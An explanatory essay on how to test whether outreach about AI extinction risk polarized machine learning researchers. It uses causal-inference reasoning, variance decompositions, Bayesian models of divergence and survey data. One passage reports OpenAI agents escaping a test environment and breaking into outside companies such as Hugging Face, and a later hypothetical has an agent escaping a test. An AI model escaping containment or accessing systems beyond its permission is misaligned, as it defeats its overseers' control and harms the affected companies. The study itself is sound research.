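# How to tell whether outreach about AI risk polarized machine learning researchers

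## The split among machine learning researchers and the two explanations of it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It produced ChatGPT and most of what people now call AI. Researchers in the field disagree sharply about where it leads. Some think that a sufficiently advanced AI system could escape human control and kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Others think that nobody has given good evidence for this. "Catastrophic AI risk" means the chance of a disaster on that scale. "Existential risk", or "x-risk", means the chance of the most extreme outcomes, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future.

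For about twenty-five years, people worried about AI risk have used books, talks, interviews, reading lists and open letters to try to get machine learning researchers to worry too. Some observers, several of them worried about AI risk themselves, suspect that this outreach annoyed researchers who might otherwise have listened, and so widened the split. This explanation is called reactive polarization, meaning growth in disagreement that would not have happened without the outreach. The other explanation, independent divergence, is that researchers would have come to disagree more anyway as AI improved, because they interpreted the same developments differently.

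### What the worried and the sceptics say

The basic case for worry compares AI to human intelligence, which let our species take resources from others, many of which died out. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argues in *Facing ai extinction* (2023) that AI systems could do the same to people. He answers readers who expect humans to stay in charge of their tools by arguing that many people would switch on a system with a 99% chance of making them enormously rich, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, reports that Krueger considers extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

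Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem longer than almost anyone, goes further. He told CNN, in a September 2026 story that Scripps News carried, that the most likely outcome is that everyone dies. He argues that an AI would kill everyone even without malice if it had any goal that more computers would serve and no reason to keep the planet habitable.

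Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told the same reporters that this is "handwaving". He disputes the scenario in which an AI designs a lethal virus, comparing making one to building with Lego without the instructions, because the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. He adds that blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on supplies have kept the weapons from becoming widespread. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that a scientific claim must be disprovable.

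Other sceptics attack the premises. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a group of researchers call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely" and say the scenario depends on dubious assumptions about how life, intelligence and technology evolve. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review the tacit assumptions in *AI going rogue?*. In *Existential Risk?*, Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, compares the fear to old panics about novels, elevators and cars, though he grants that this one is more intense and has prominent scientists behind it.

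Soares and Xing disagree about more than a probability. Soares thinks the details of the method are beside the point, since a system much smarter than people would find methods that people can't foresee. Xing wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone writes a law. They differ over what a forecast has to contain before it deserves attention, and no fact about this year's models obviously settles that. Many researchers sit somewhere between the two, for what it's worth: the median respondent to a 2022 survey put 5% on the worst outcome, according to Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*

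### A short history of the outreach

AI safety began outside machine learning departments. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern work on AI alignment (making AI systems act in accordance with human values) to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI around 2000. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything, including people, into them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience. Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking also issued warnings around that time. The name "AI safety" caught on around 2015, according to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, and in 2016 Stuart Russell, a respected mainstream computer scientist, founded an AI safety research centre at Berkeley.

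By the early 2020s some of the people doing outreach were tailoring it to researchers. Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) for academics, and Hendrycks later explained that the paper did not discuss existential risk at length because many academics would have been put off by it. He told the Alignment Newsletter that he wanted over a third of the machine learning community to work on safety. That would need thousands of people, far more than the small effective altruism community could supply. (Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and it took up AI risk early.)

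Others went to researchers one at a time. In February and March 2022 interviewers asked 97 of them about the alignment problem, among other things. Five to six months later, 51% said that the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, as *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews* records. Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave 28 authors from the main conferences a set of introductory readings and talks, and asked how much they liked and agreed with each one. They published the ratings as *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*

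Then came the spring of 2023, which *Attention on existential risk from AI* sets out by date:

- 14 March: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter that asks AI labs to pause the training of more powerful systems.
- 29 March: Yudkowsky argues in *Time* magazine that AI development should shut down.
- Early May: Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, leaves Google to warn about AI.
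- 30 May: the Center for AI Safety publishes a statement on extinction risk, with Hinton and several heads of AI labs among the signatories.

Public attention faded after that. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that people got used to AI at work and at school and stopped talking about the end of the world. The outreach continued. Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

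In July 2026 the outreach came from a new group. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary (Nolan, 2026). A different letter that month defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison (2026) noticed that Anthropic had not signed it.

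Most of these letters were requests to governments or companies, and researchers were either bystanders or people asked to sign. The interviews and reading lists were directed at researchers themselves, so the effect of one kind of outreach is weak evidence about the effect of the other.

### The case that outreach provoked the opposition

Backlash is when outreach makes a person less concerned about AI risk, or more hostile to the concern. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the crudest version, in which a worried person accuses a researcher of bringing on the apocalypse and the researcher tells him to get lost. The lasting damage comes later, when someone offers a better argument and the researcher dismisses it because he thinks he has already heard it and that it was stupid.

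Polite outreach may not prevent polarization. Krueger wrote *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* to explain why sensible researchers dismiss AI risk, and one reader added a less flattering reason. If AI is dangerous, the people building it are doing harm. Because that work also gives them income, status and much of the meaning in their lives, the easiest response is to dismiss the argument.

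Some researchers also distrust the people associated with the argument. Donors with ties to effective altruism pay for much of the field. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024, according to Transformer, a magazine it also funds. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that academics had felt as suspicious as they would of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has written that some established researchers place the regulars of LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion happens, on the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and feel most certain.

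The content can also put researchers off. The 28 researchers in the reading pilot preferred technical pieces by machine learning researchers. Complaints about philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear recurred in their comments.

All of this makes it plausible that outreach irritated researchers, but it is much weaker evidence that outreach polarized them. The scene with the angry researcher is hypothetical, and the pilot measured whether people liked the texts, not whether their beliefs changed. A researcher who finds the whole thing cultish and stops reading may keep the views she already had.

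Outreach can also widen a split without offending anybody. Suppose the 51% who reported a lasting effect mostly became more worried, while the rest did not change their minds. The group's views would probably end up further apart than they started, even if every conversation had been pleasant.

### The case that researchers would have split anyway

Krueger's own explanation in 2023 was "cultural and historical". AI had been through several cycles of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they built human-level intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks, such as driving a car. People with that training were bound to react differently to talk of superintelligence than people who had entered the field because of it.

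His list of heuristics supports the same explanation, because a researcher can apply every one of them without ever having met an annoying activist. The heuristics are rules of thumb that busy people use to decide which arguments deserve an hour. A researcher might dismiss AI risk because prophets of technological doom have usually been wrong, or because the threat isn't concrete, nobody can test it, and it doesn't resemble anything the researcher has seen a real system do. One reader who already knew the arguments for AI risk still found six of the eight heuristics compelling.

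Employers plausibly matter too. Somebody inside a leading lab may use a system months before its release, while a professor reads about it afterwards, so they differ in evidence as well as salary. Events can also change people's views without any outreach. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and no supporter of slowdowns, said he felt this one "viscerally" and began to talk about pacing development. A sceptic could see the same break-in as an ordinary failure of computer security. If enough people split that way, disagreement would grow without outreach causing it.

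The weak point is the word "anyway". Krueger expects a researcher to consider a well-made case from someone they respect, but he is much less sure that a researcher should have to spend any time on the subject after "a few headlines about Elon". So researchers already had these rules of thumb, but the form of the outreach helped determine whether they applied them. Some of what looks like independent divergence may be a reaction to the particular outreach people received.

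### Or the disagreement was there all along

A third possibility is that outreach changed few minds and made existing opinions visible. When an open letter circulated, people who had never spoken about extinction had to sign it, decline, or explain in public why they thought it was wrong.

There are reasons to think that opinions had been hidden. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", which is a good reason for a junior researcher to keep quiet about it. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. And Grace found a block of very pessimistic answers in 2022 that had not stood out in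 2016, so at least part of the spread was older than the letters of 2023. (It was not older than outreach as a whole.)

This would be a much less worrying story. It would also look, to anyone counting angry posts, exactly like polarization.

### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

The best-documented case of hostile framing is a dispute between two groups who both think AI does harm. AI ethics researchers study injuries that are already happening, such as biased hiring software and the mistreatment of workers. AI safety researchers, as most people use the term, concentrate on future systems that might escape control. (The label is itself in dispute. *What Is AI Safety? (2025)* starts from the simple idea that any work to prevent harm from AI belongs to the field, and presents evidence that its members often speak and act otherwise.)

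Ethics researchers were among the fiercest critics of the March 2023 pause letter. They said it gave disproportionate attention to speculative dangers and disregarded the harm the industry was already doing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects what each side says about the other. Critics on the ethics side have called the fear of extinction a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and some trace its roots to eugenics. People on the safety side have dismissed bias and discrimination as "pet issues". The two sides also fight over money and attention, though *Attention on existential risk from AI* disputes the charge that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms.

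Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, call the worst of this "radical confrontation", meaning efforts mainly to discredit the other side. They argue that when people do this through hasty blog posts and social media, it hardens divisions, puts newcomers off, and crowds out anyone with a mixed view. This is close to describing reactive polarization, and it may well be right. But their data are the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers, which can show which topics the two fields share (transparency and weak governance, for instance) but not whether confrontation changed anyone's views.

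Bristow and colleagues also offer support for the opposite reading. They think the quarrel stems partly from disagreement about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and partly from differences in values and academic background. They note that the tension had existed for several years before the letter drew attention to it. They also find that the two sides support many of the same policies. A study that treats hostility to extinction talk as a belief that AI is safe would misclassify many ethics researchers.

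### Why two rising lines settle nothing

Suppose a couple starts seeing a marriage counsellor in March, and by December they argue more than ever. The counselling could have caused this. But couples usually seek counselling when something is already wrong, and whatever sent them there, perhaps a lost job, could also have caused the arguments. Or they may have been angry all along, and the sessions gave them a place to say so.

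The lost job is a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Advances in AI are confounders here because they prompt outreach and also give researchers something new to disagree about. GPT-4 came out eight days before the pause letter, and "Pacing the Frontier" appeared one week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anyone who compares opinions from before and after either letter is measuring the combined effect of the letter and the event that preceded it.

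Comparing couples who went to counselling with couples who didn't is no better, because the two groups differed before the first session. This problem is called selection, which means that the people in one group, or in the data at all, differ from the rest in ways that affect the answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in a large survey on the future of AI after judging that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others like him did the same, the survey undercounted sceptics because of its subject. Selection also makes it harder to interpret the finding in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) that the experts least familiar with safety research are the least concerned. Reading about the risk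 may worry people, or it may be that only people who are already worried read about it.

Measuring the effect of outreach means comparing what researchers believe with what the same researchers would have believed at the same date had the outreach not happened. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so a study has to use a stand-in, usually other researchers whom the outreach missed for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Such researchers are hard to find because people in the profession go to the same few conferences and read the same news.

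## Stating the question so that data can answer it

"Did outreach polarize machine learning researchers?" is too vague for a study to answer because it doesn't specify which outreach, what to compare it with, or which opinions have to move apart for the answer to be yes. That last choice can affect the result. Given the same answers from the same researchers, one standard measure of disagreement can make a backlash look minor, while another can make it look like half of the split.

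### Splitting the growth in disagreement

Spread means how far apart opinions lie in a group. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the group's average. Suppose researchers estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the standard deviation of their estimates rises from 4 percentage points in 2015 to 10 points now. Those 6 points of growth split into two parts:

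> growth in spread = (spread now with outreach − spread now without it) + (spread now without it − spread at the start)

The first bracket is reactive polarization and the second is independent divergence. The equation always holds because "spread now without it" is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels out. The two surveys are therefore consistent with any value of that term. If the spread would have reached 5 points without outreach, then outreach caused 5 of the 6 points of growth. If it would have reached 9, outreach caused 1. If it would have reached 12, outreach narrowed the spread by 2 points while everything else widened it by 8.

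The same problem exists for each person. *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio* (2020), a paper on trial statistics, splits a participant's final score into the starting score, the change that would have happened without treatment, and the effect of treatment. Suppose a researcher put the risk at 5% in 2022 and puts it at 1% now. Her two answers would be the same whether unimpressive AI models lowered her estimate to 3% and an irritating letter lowered it further, or the models lowered it to 0.5% and a good talk raised it to 1%.

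"Without outreach" also needs a definition. A world in which nobody had warned about AI risk since 2000 would differ from ours in too many ways for any data to describe it. For example, some people who joined the field because of those warnings would be doing something else. Researchers can feasibly study the effect of something smaller, such as one letter, one lecture, or a year of events at one university, but the result applies only to the outreach they studied.

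AI progress and outreach may widen the spread only in combination. Suppose the spread stays at 4 points if models improve and nobody does outreach, stays at 4 if people do outreach and models don't improve, and rises to 10 only if both happen. The equation attributes all 6 points of growth to outreach, since none of it would have happened without outreach. But a study of the effect of AI progress would correctly attribute the same 6 points to AI progress. So finding that outreach caused the growth doesn't rule out AI progress as a cause, and the percentages attributed to each need not add up to 100.

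### How spread grows when nobody hardens

Suppose half of a field is receptive to the argument for AI risk and half is sceptical, and everyone starts at 5%. Outreach moves the receptive half to 20% and leaves the sceptics at 5%. The standard deviation rises from zero to 7.5 percentage points. This is reactive polarization, even though there was no backlash.

A formula shows what determines the result in general. Write Y0 for the answer a researcher would give today without outreach, Y1 for the answer with it, and τ (the Greek letter tau) for the difference between them, which is the effect of outreach on that person. Then:

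> Var(Y1) − Var(Y0) = Var(τ) + 2Cov(Y0, τ)

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if people with a higher Y0 tend to have a higher τ, and negative if they tend to have a lower τ. The formula follows from writing Y1 as Y0 + τ and taking the variance of the sum. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives an equivalent identity for randomized experiments.

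Outreach changes the spread in two ways. Var(τ) measures how unequally outreach affects people. It can't be negative, so it can only add to the spread. The covariance is positive if outreach mostly raises the estimates of people who would have been worried anyway, and the spread then grows further. If outreach mostly raises sceptics' estimates, the covariance is negative and can easily outweigh Var(τ), which narrows the spread.

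Here is the formula at work on a field in which, without outreach, half would say 2% and half would say 20%.

| What outreach does | Sceptical half | Worried half | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2% | 20% | 9 points |
| Raises everyone by 4 points | 6% | 24% | 9 points |
| Raises only the worried, by 8 points | 2% | 28% | 13 points |
| Raises only the sceptics, by 8 points | 10% | 20% | 5 points |
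| Lowers only the worried, by 8 points | 2% | 12% | 5 points |

Outreach raises average concern by 4 points in three of the rows, so a study that reported only the average could not distinguish them. In the last row, outreach causes backlash without polarization, because it irritates the people who already agreed with it and the field's views end up closer together. Studies therefore need to test for backlash and polarization separately.

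An experiment that assigns outreach at random can measure the left side of the formula, because the untreated group shows the spread of Y0 and the treated group shows the spread of Y1. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) credits Raudenbush and Bloom with observing that a smaller variance in the treated group implies a negative association between the effect and the untreated outcome. For outreach, this would mean that it tended to raise sceptics' estimates more than those of worried researchers, or to lower worried researchers' estimates more than those of sceptics.

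In a precedent from medicine, Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, reanalysed a trial that randomly gave depressed patients either online therapy plus usual care, or usual care while they waited for therapy. Four months later, 210 of the 297 patients filled in a depression questionnaire, on which higher scores mean worse depression. The therapy group averaged 14.5, with a standard deviation of 11.2, and the waiting group averaged 22.0, with a standard deviation of 13.5. The therapy group's scores were less spread out because therapy had helped the most depressed patients most.

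Even in that trial, which had an obvious effect on the average, the evidence about spread was weak. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in variance ran from −118 to +4, so it just included zero. When 11 trials of computer-based treatment were pooled, the variance in the treated groups was about 0.82 times that in the control groups, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.00. A study of machine learning researchers is unlikely to recruit as many people as those 11 trials did, so it could easily show that outreach changed the average opinion but provide almost no evidence about polarization.

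If an effect varies between people, the two groups will usually have different variances. Mills and colleagues write that they will, without qualification, but the two terms on the right of the formula can cancel. If outreach moved the researchers at 2% to 20% and those at 20% to 2%, every researcher would have changed their mind and the spread would be the same.

### Percentage points or log-odds

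In the earlier example, everyone in the field starts at 5%. If outreach annoys the sceptics, so that they drop to 1% while the receptive half rises to 20%, the standard deviation becomes 9.5 points. It was 7.5 points when the sceptics stayed at 5%, so the backlash adds only 2 points.

A sceptic whose estimate falls from 5% to 1% has moved only four percentage points but now thinks a catastrophe is a fifth as likely as before. The change is large in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p) for a probability p. On this scale, the standard deviation is 0.78 if the sceptics stay at 5% and about twice that, 1.60, if a backlash takes them to 1%.

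Whether the field polarized can even depend on which of the two scales is used. Suppose half the field would say 1% and half would say 10%, and outreach doubles everyone's odds. The sceptics rise to about 2% and the others to about 18%. The standard deviation grows from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points, but in log-odds it doesn't change, because everyone moved by the same amount. Mills and colleagues warn of the same problem in medicine, where a treatment that works identically on everyone can still change the variance of an outcome if that variance depends on the outcome's average.

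Log-odds are probably closer to how people think about uncertainty. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, cite several studies in which people's subjective estimates often corresponded to log-odds. But log-odds exaggerate differences among tiny probabilities. Someone who goes from 1% to 0.1% counts as moving further than someone who goes from 5% to 30%, and the researcher who wrote "0.1%" probably didn't mean anything so exact. An answer of 0% has no log-odds, so the analyst has to replace the zero with some small number, and the choice of number can determine the result.

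A few extreme people can dominate the standard deviation. If 97 researchers out of 100 say 5% and three say 90%, the standard deviation is 14.5 points, which is higher than in the field that split evenly between 20% and 1%. Most people would call the split field polarized and say that the other has three outliers. In log-odds, the standard deviation is higher for the split field (1.60) than for the field with outliers (0.88).

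Analysts should choose their main measure of polarization before they see the data, and report the other measures alongside it. They should also show how many people gave each answer, since no single number distinguishes two camps from a broad spread of opinion.

### Why a perfect experiment can't count the people who hardened

Even a very large, perfectly randomized experiment gives only a range for how many researchers the outreach turned against the people who run it, though they will probably want an exact number.

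Suppose 30% of researchers would be dismissive without outreach and 32% would be dismissive with it. Outreach may have left the original 30% dismissive and turned another 2% dismissive. Or it may have won over all of the original 30% and turned a different 32% dismissive. The share that outreach turned dismissive could be anywhere from 2% to 32%. It can't be higher because everyone in that group must be among the 32% who are dismissive with outreach. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it observes each person either with outreach or without it, never both.

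This limit applies to experiments in general. *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (Clements, Heckman and Smith, 1994) showed that experiments usually determine only the average effect of a programme, not the median effect or the distribution of effects. The exception is a programme that affects everyone equally. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), reports that classical probability inequalities, which produce ranges like the one above, don't narrow the possibilities much.

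Two things can narrow the range, and the first is an assumption. When Clements and colleagues analysed data on women's earnings and employment from a social experiment, they got plausible results only by assuming a strong link between how a woman would do with the programme and how she would do without it. For machine learning researchers, the extreme version of this assumption is that outreach never softens anyone who would otherwise be dismissive, which makes the answer exactly 2%. But softening dismissive people is the purpose of outreach, so this assumes that outreach never works.

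Background information about the participants can also narrow the range. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest range that the data allow when people can be sorted into groups before treatment. Suppose half of the field had already called AI risk worth studying. In that half, 5% are dismissive without outreach and 4% with it. In the other half, the figures are 55% and 60%. The overall figures are still 30% and 32%, but outreach can have hardened at most 4% of the first half and between 5% and 45% of the second. This narrows the range for the whole field from between 2% and 32% to between 2.5% and 24.5%.

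This is better, but the range is still wide. Kallus also proves that it shrinks to a single number only when everyone within each group would respond the same way under at least one of the two conditions, and no questionnaire will sort researchers into groups that uniform.

The lower end of the range is still useful. If the dismissive share is really higher with outreach, then outreach must have hardened someone, but an unchanged share doesn't prove that outreach was harmless. Researchers who want a definite answer should ask about the average or the spread, which an experiment can identify, and report the number of people who hardened as a range.

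### What to ask researchers

So far the outcome has been an estimate of risk, which is convenient because it is a number. But the estimate is easy to misread, because the answer to "What is the chance of a catastrophe?" depends on what counts as a catastrophe, the time frame, and whether the respondent has ever thought about it in terms of probabilities.

Support for policies is closer to what governments care about, but it depends on a lot besides beliefs about risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 20% might oppose a pause because she thinks it would give the lead to a less careful developer, while one who puts it at 1% might support regulation because he is worried about biased hiring software.

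Hostility and willingness to collaborate may be the outcomes that matter most for field-building. A researcher could keep her risk estimate at 5% for a decade and, because of one unpleasant dinner, stop accepting students who want to work on AI safety. Her estimate would not show that change. It would be better to ask her whether she would co-author a paper with someone from the field, supervise a thesis in it, or attend a workshop, and whether she thinks the people on the other side are honest. How she responds to the next thesis proposal would be better evidence than her answers.

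The largest collection of opinions that bears on several of these outcomes at once comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of machine learning that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, which ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023. The 327 respondents had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and they made up about 5% of those who qualified. Respondents had to agree or disagree with each statement, at least weakly, unless they called it ill-posed, said they knew too little, or declined to answer.

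Of the survey respondents who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems. A larger share, 58%, agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey deliberately left undefined, should be a significant priority for the field.

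In these answers, respondents don't split into an alarmed camp and a relaxed one. Twenty-three percent thought both that a catastrophe was plausible and that the future impact of their field would be good. When Michael and colleagues looked for clusters of opinion, the strongest one, which concerned whether to bet on ever larger models, explained only 11.7% of the variation. The beliefs that a catastrophe is plausible and that most NLP research is dubious science were among the opinions most closely tied to a different cluster. So some of the 36% may have been worried about shoddy technology rather than superintelligence.

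Polarization can also mean that opinions become bundled, so that someone's view of AI risk predicts her views on regulation, on large models and on which colleagues have poor judgment. No measure of spread on a single question can detect bundling, but correlations between answers to different questions can. The Metasurvey provides a rough picture of those correlations from before the spring of 2023.

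Unusually, its respondents also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Their predictions were least accurate for the claim that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree, and 17% did. They correctly predicted that their colleagues were split on AGI. Their average prediction for regulation was also accurate, though 31% of respondents expected at most a fifth of their colleagues to support it.

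Asking researchers to predict their colleagues' views matters because outreach can change those predictions without changing anyone's own views. An argument over an open letter might convince researchers that the field had split into two camps even if their own opinions hadn't changed. That perception would have consequences. Michael and colleagues give the example of a junior researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she thinks the community doesn't value it.

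A survey doesn't directly measure private belief either. Michael and colleagues suggest treating the answers as something between belief and signalling, since a person may agree with a statement because she identifies with the camp that usually makes it. This complicates a before-and-after comparison. If agreeing that "AI could cause a catastrophe" becomes a sign of membership in one camp after a letter, sceptics may reject the sentence more firmly without having changed their estimate of the risk. Comparing anonymous answers, answers under the respondent's name, and public statements by the same people would help to separate belief from signalling. If the gap between them widened after a letter, that would suggest the letter had changed what people were willing to say.

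### How the same evidence can push careful people apart

Jern and colleagues show that two researchers can see the same thing and change their views in opposite directions without either of them being biased.

Their simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she reasonably concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and just as reasonably concludes that Jones is.

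Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. A person's new odds on a hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The odds rise if the ratio is above 1 and fall if it is below 1, so two people who agree on the ratio must move in the same direction. People can move in opposite directions if they disagree about another fact that changes what the evidence means, such as who is playing white in a chess game.

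An experiment by Plous, which Jern and colleagues discuss, closely resembles the AI case. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read identical descriptions of a breakdown at a nuclear plant that was safely contained. Afterward, supporters were surer that nuclear power is safe, and opponents were surer that it isn't. This could be bias, but it could also follow from different beliefs about what makes a plant safe. Someone who thinks that breakdowns are inevitable and that good plants contain them would take the description as evidence of safety, while someone who thinks that a safe plant wouldn't break down at all would take it as evidence of danger.

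Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and its developer shuts it down. A researcher at 20% thinks this is twice as likely to happen if advanced AI will be hard to control, so she doubles her odds and arrives at 33%. A researcher at 5% thinks a quick shutdown is twice as likely if control works, so he halves his odds and arrives at 2.6%. The gap between them has roughly doubled, from 15 points to about 31, without any outreach.

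It is unclear how often this happens in real life. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiments can't rule out that participants reasoned this way. When they simulated simple situations where divergence was possible, with randomly chosen assumptions, the two simulated people diverged in roughly 5% to 12% of runs, depending on the set-up. Their examples also don't explain why, in some experiments, only people with strong initial opinions diverged.

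*Rational Polarization*, a philosophical paper, raises a deeper objection. On the standard Bayesian account, your opinion today must equal your best estimate of what you will rationally think tomorrow. If you can predict that tomorrow's news will make you more dismissive, you should be more dismissive already. Alice and Bob can rationally diverge after one glance at a chessboard, but neither can rationally expect to move in a known direction. A sceptic who knows in advance that every AI incident will leave him less worried doesn't fit this account. The paper itself concludes that predictable polarization can be rational and that the standard assumptions must be dropped.

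Researchers can diverge rationally and still do so because of outreach. A researcher who trusts the signatories of an open letter takes it as evidence that serious people are worried, while one who thinks the signatories profit from hype takes it as evidence that the hype has reached a new stage. Both may be reasoning well, but if they drift apart because of the letter, that is reactive polarization. Whether researchers reacted sensibly therefore doesn't settle whether outreach polarized them.

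A study can measure some of this by asking researchers in advance what they would conclude from a given event or letter, and how much they trust the people behind it. Research on climate opinion offers a precedent. *Rational Irrationality* reports that fitting models like those of Jern and colleagues to experimental data can help identify the factors that contribute to polarization.

### What each explanation predicts

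Outreach can polarize researchers by provoking a backlash or by persuading unevenly, convincing some and leaving others where they were. These call for different remedies, so they need separate predictions. The rival explanations are that researchers' opinions diverged for reasons unrelated to outreach, or that outreach only made existing opinions visible.

Timing is the easiest prediction to check but probably the least useful, because letters tend to follow AI news within days, which makes their effects hard to separate. The amount of outreach a person received is a better test if chance decided it, but worried people seek out more outreach than others do. The messenger's identity may be the best test when experimenters assign it at random. If the same text puts people off only when it carries the name of an organization they distrust, AI progress can't explain the difference. The direction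 in which people's views moved separates backlash from uneven persuasion, within the limits on counting individuals, but only when compared with where those views would have been without outreach. Changes in who belongs to the field, or in who answers the survey, can produce any of these patterns.

| Explanation | Timing | Dose | Messenger | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backlash | Views shift after outreach, even when there is no AI news | More outreach hardens more people | Distrusted messengers do the most damage | Some people become less concerned or more hostile than they would have been |
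| Uneven persuasion | Views shift after outreach, even when there is no AI news | More outreach convinces more people, mainly receptive ones | Trusted messengers convince more people; the split widens if those people were already receptive | Receptive people become more concerned and the rest stay put |
| Independent divergence | Views shift after new models and incidents, with or without outreach | No effect among otherwise similar people | No effect | Worried and sceptical people can each become surer |
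| Existing opinions made visible | Public statements jump after a letter; private answers don't | More requests to take a side produce more public statements | Affects who speaks up, not what they privately believe | Both sides become louder; private views stay put |

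## What repeated surveys of researchers can and cannot show

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It asked almost the same questions each time, so its surveys are the natural place to look for growing disagreement. But they are repeated cross-sections, with a new sample each round, so they can't show how any one person's opinion changed.

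*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 rounds in detail. AI Impacts published the results of the last round only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

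| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Response rate | Respondents | Median risk of extinction or similar | Want more priority for safety research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | Somewhat above 15% | 352 | Not asked | 49% |
| Summer 2022 | A random half of the authors at two conferences | 17% | 738 | 5% | 68% |
| October 2023 | Authors at six venues | 15% | 2,778 | 5% | 70% |
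| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 10% | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

The risk column comes from a question about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, about half of the respondents got this wording. A quarter were asked only about outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the last quarter were asked only about the next 100 years.

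Everyone also answered an older question, in use since 2016. Respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

### The median doubled, but opinion barely moved

Between 2023 and 2024, the median on the general wording doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), to 18.3% in 2024. The change in the median alone does not show that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

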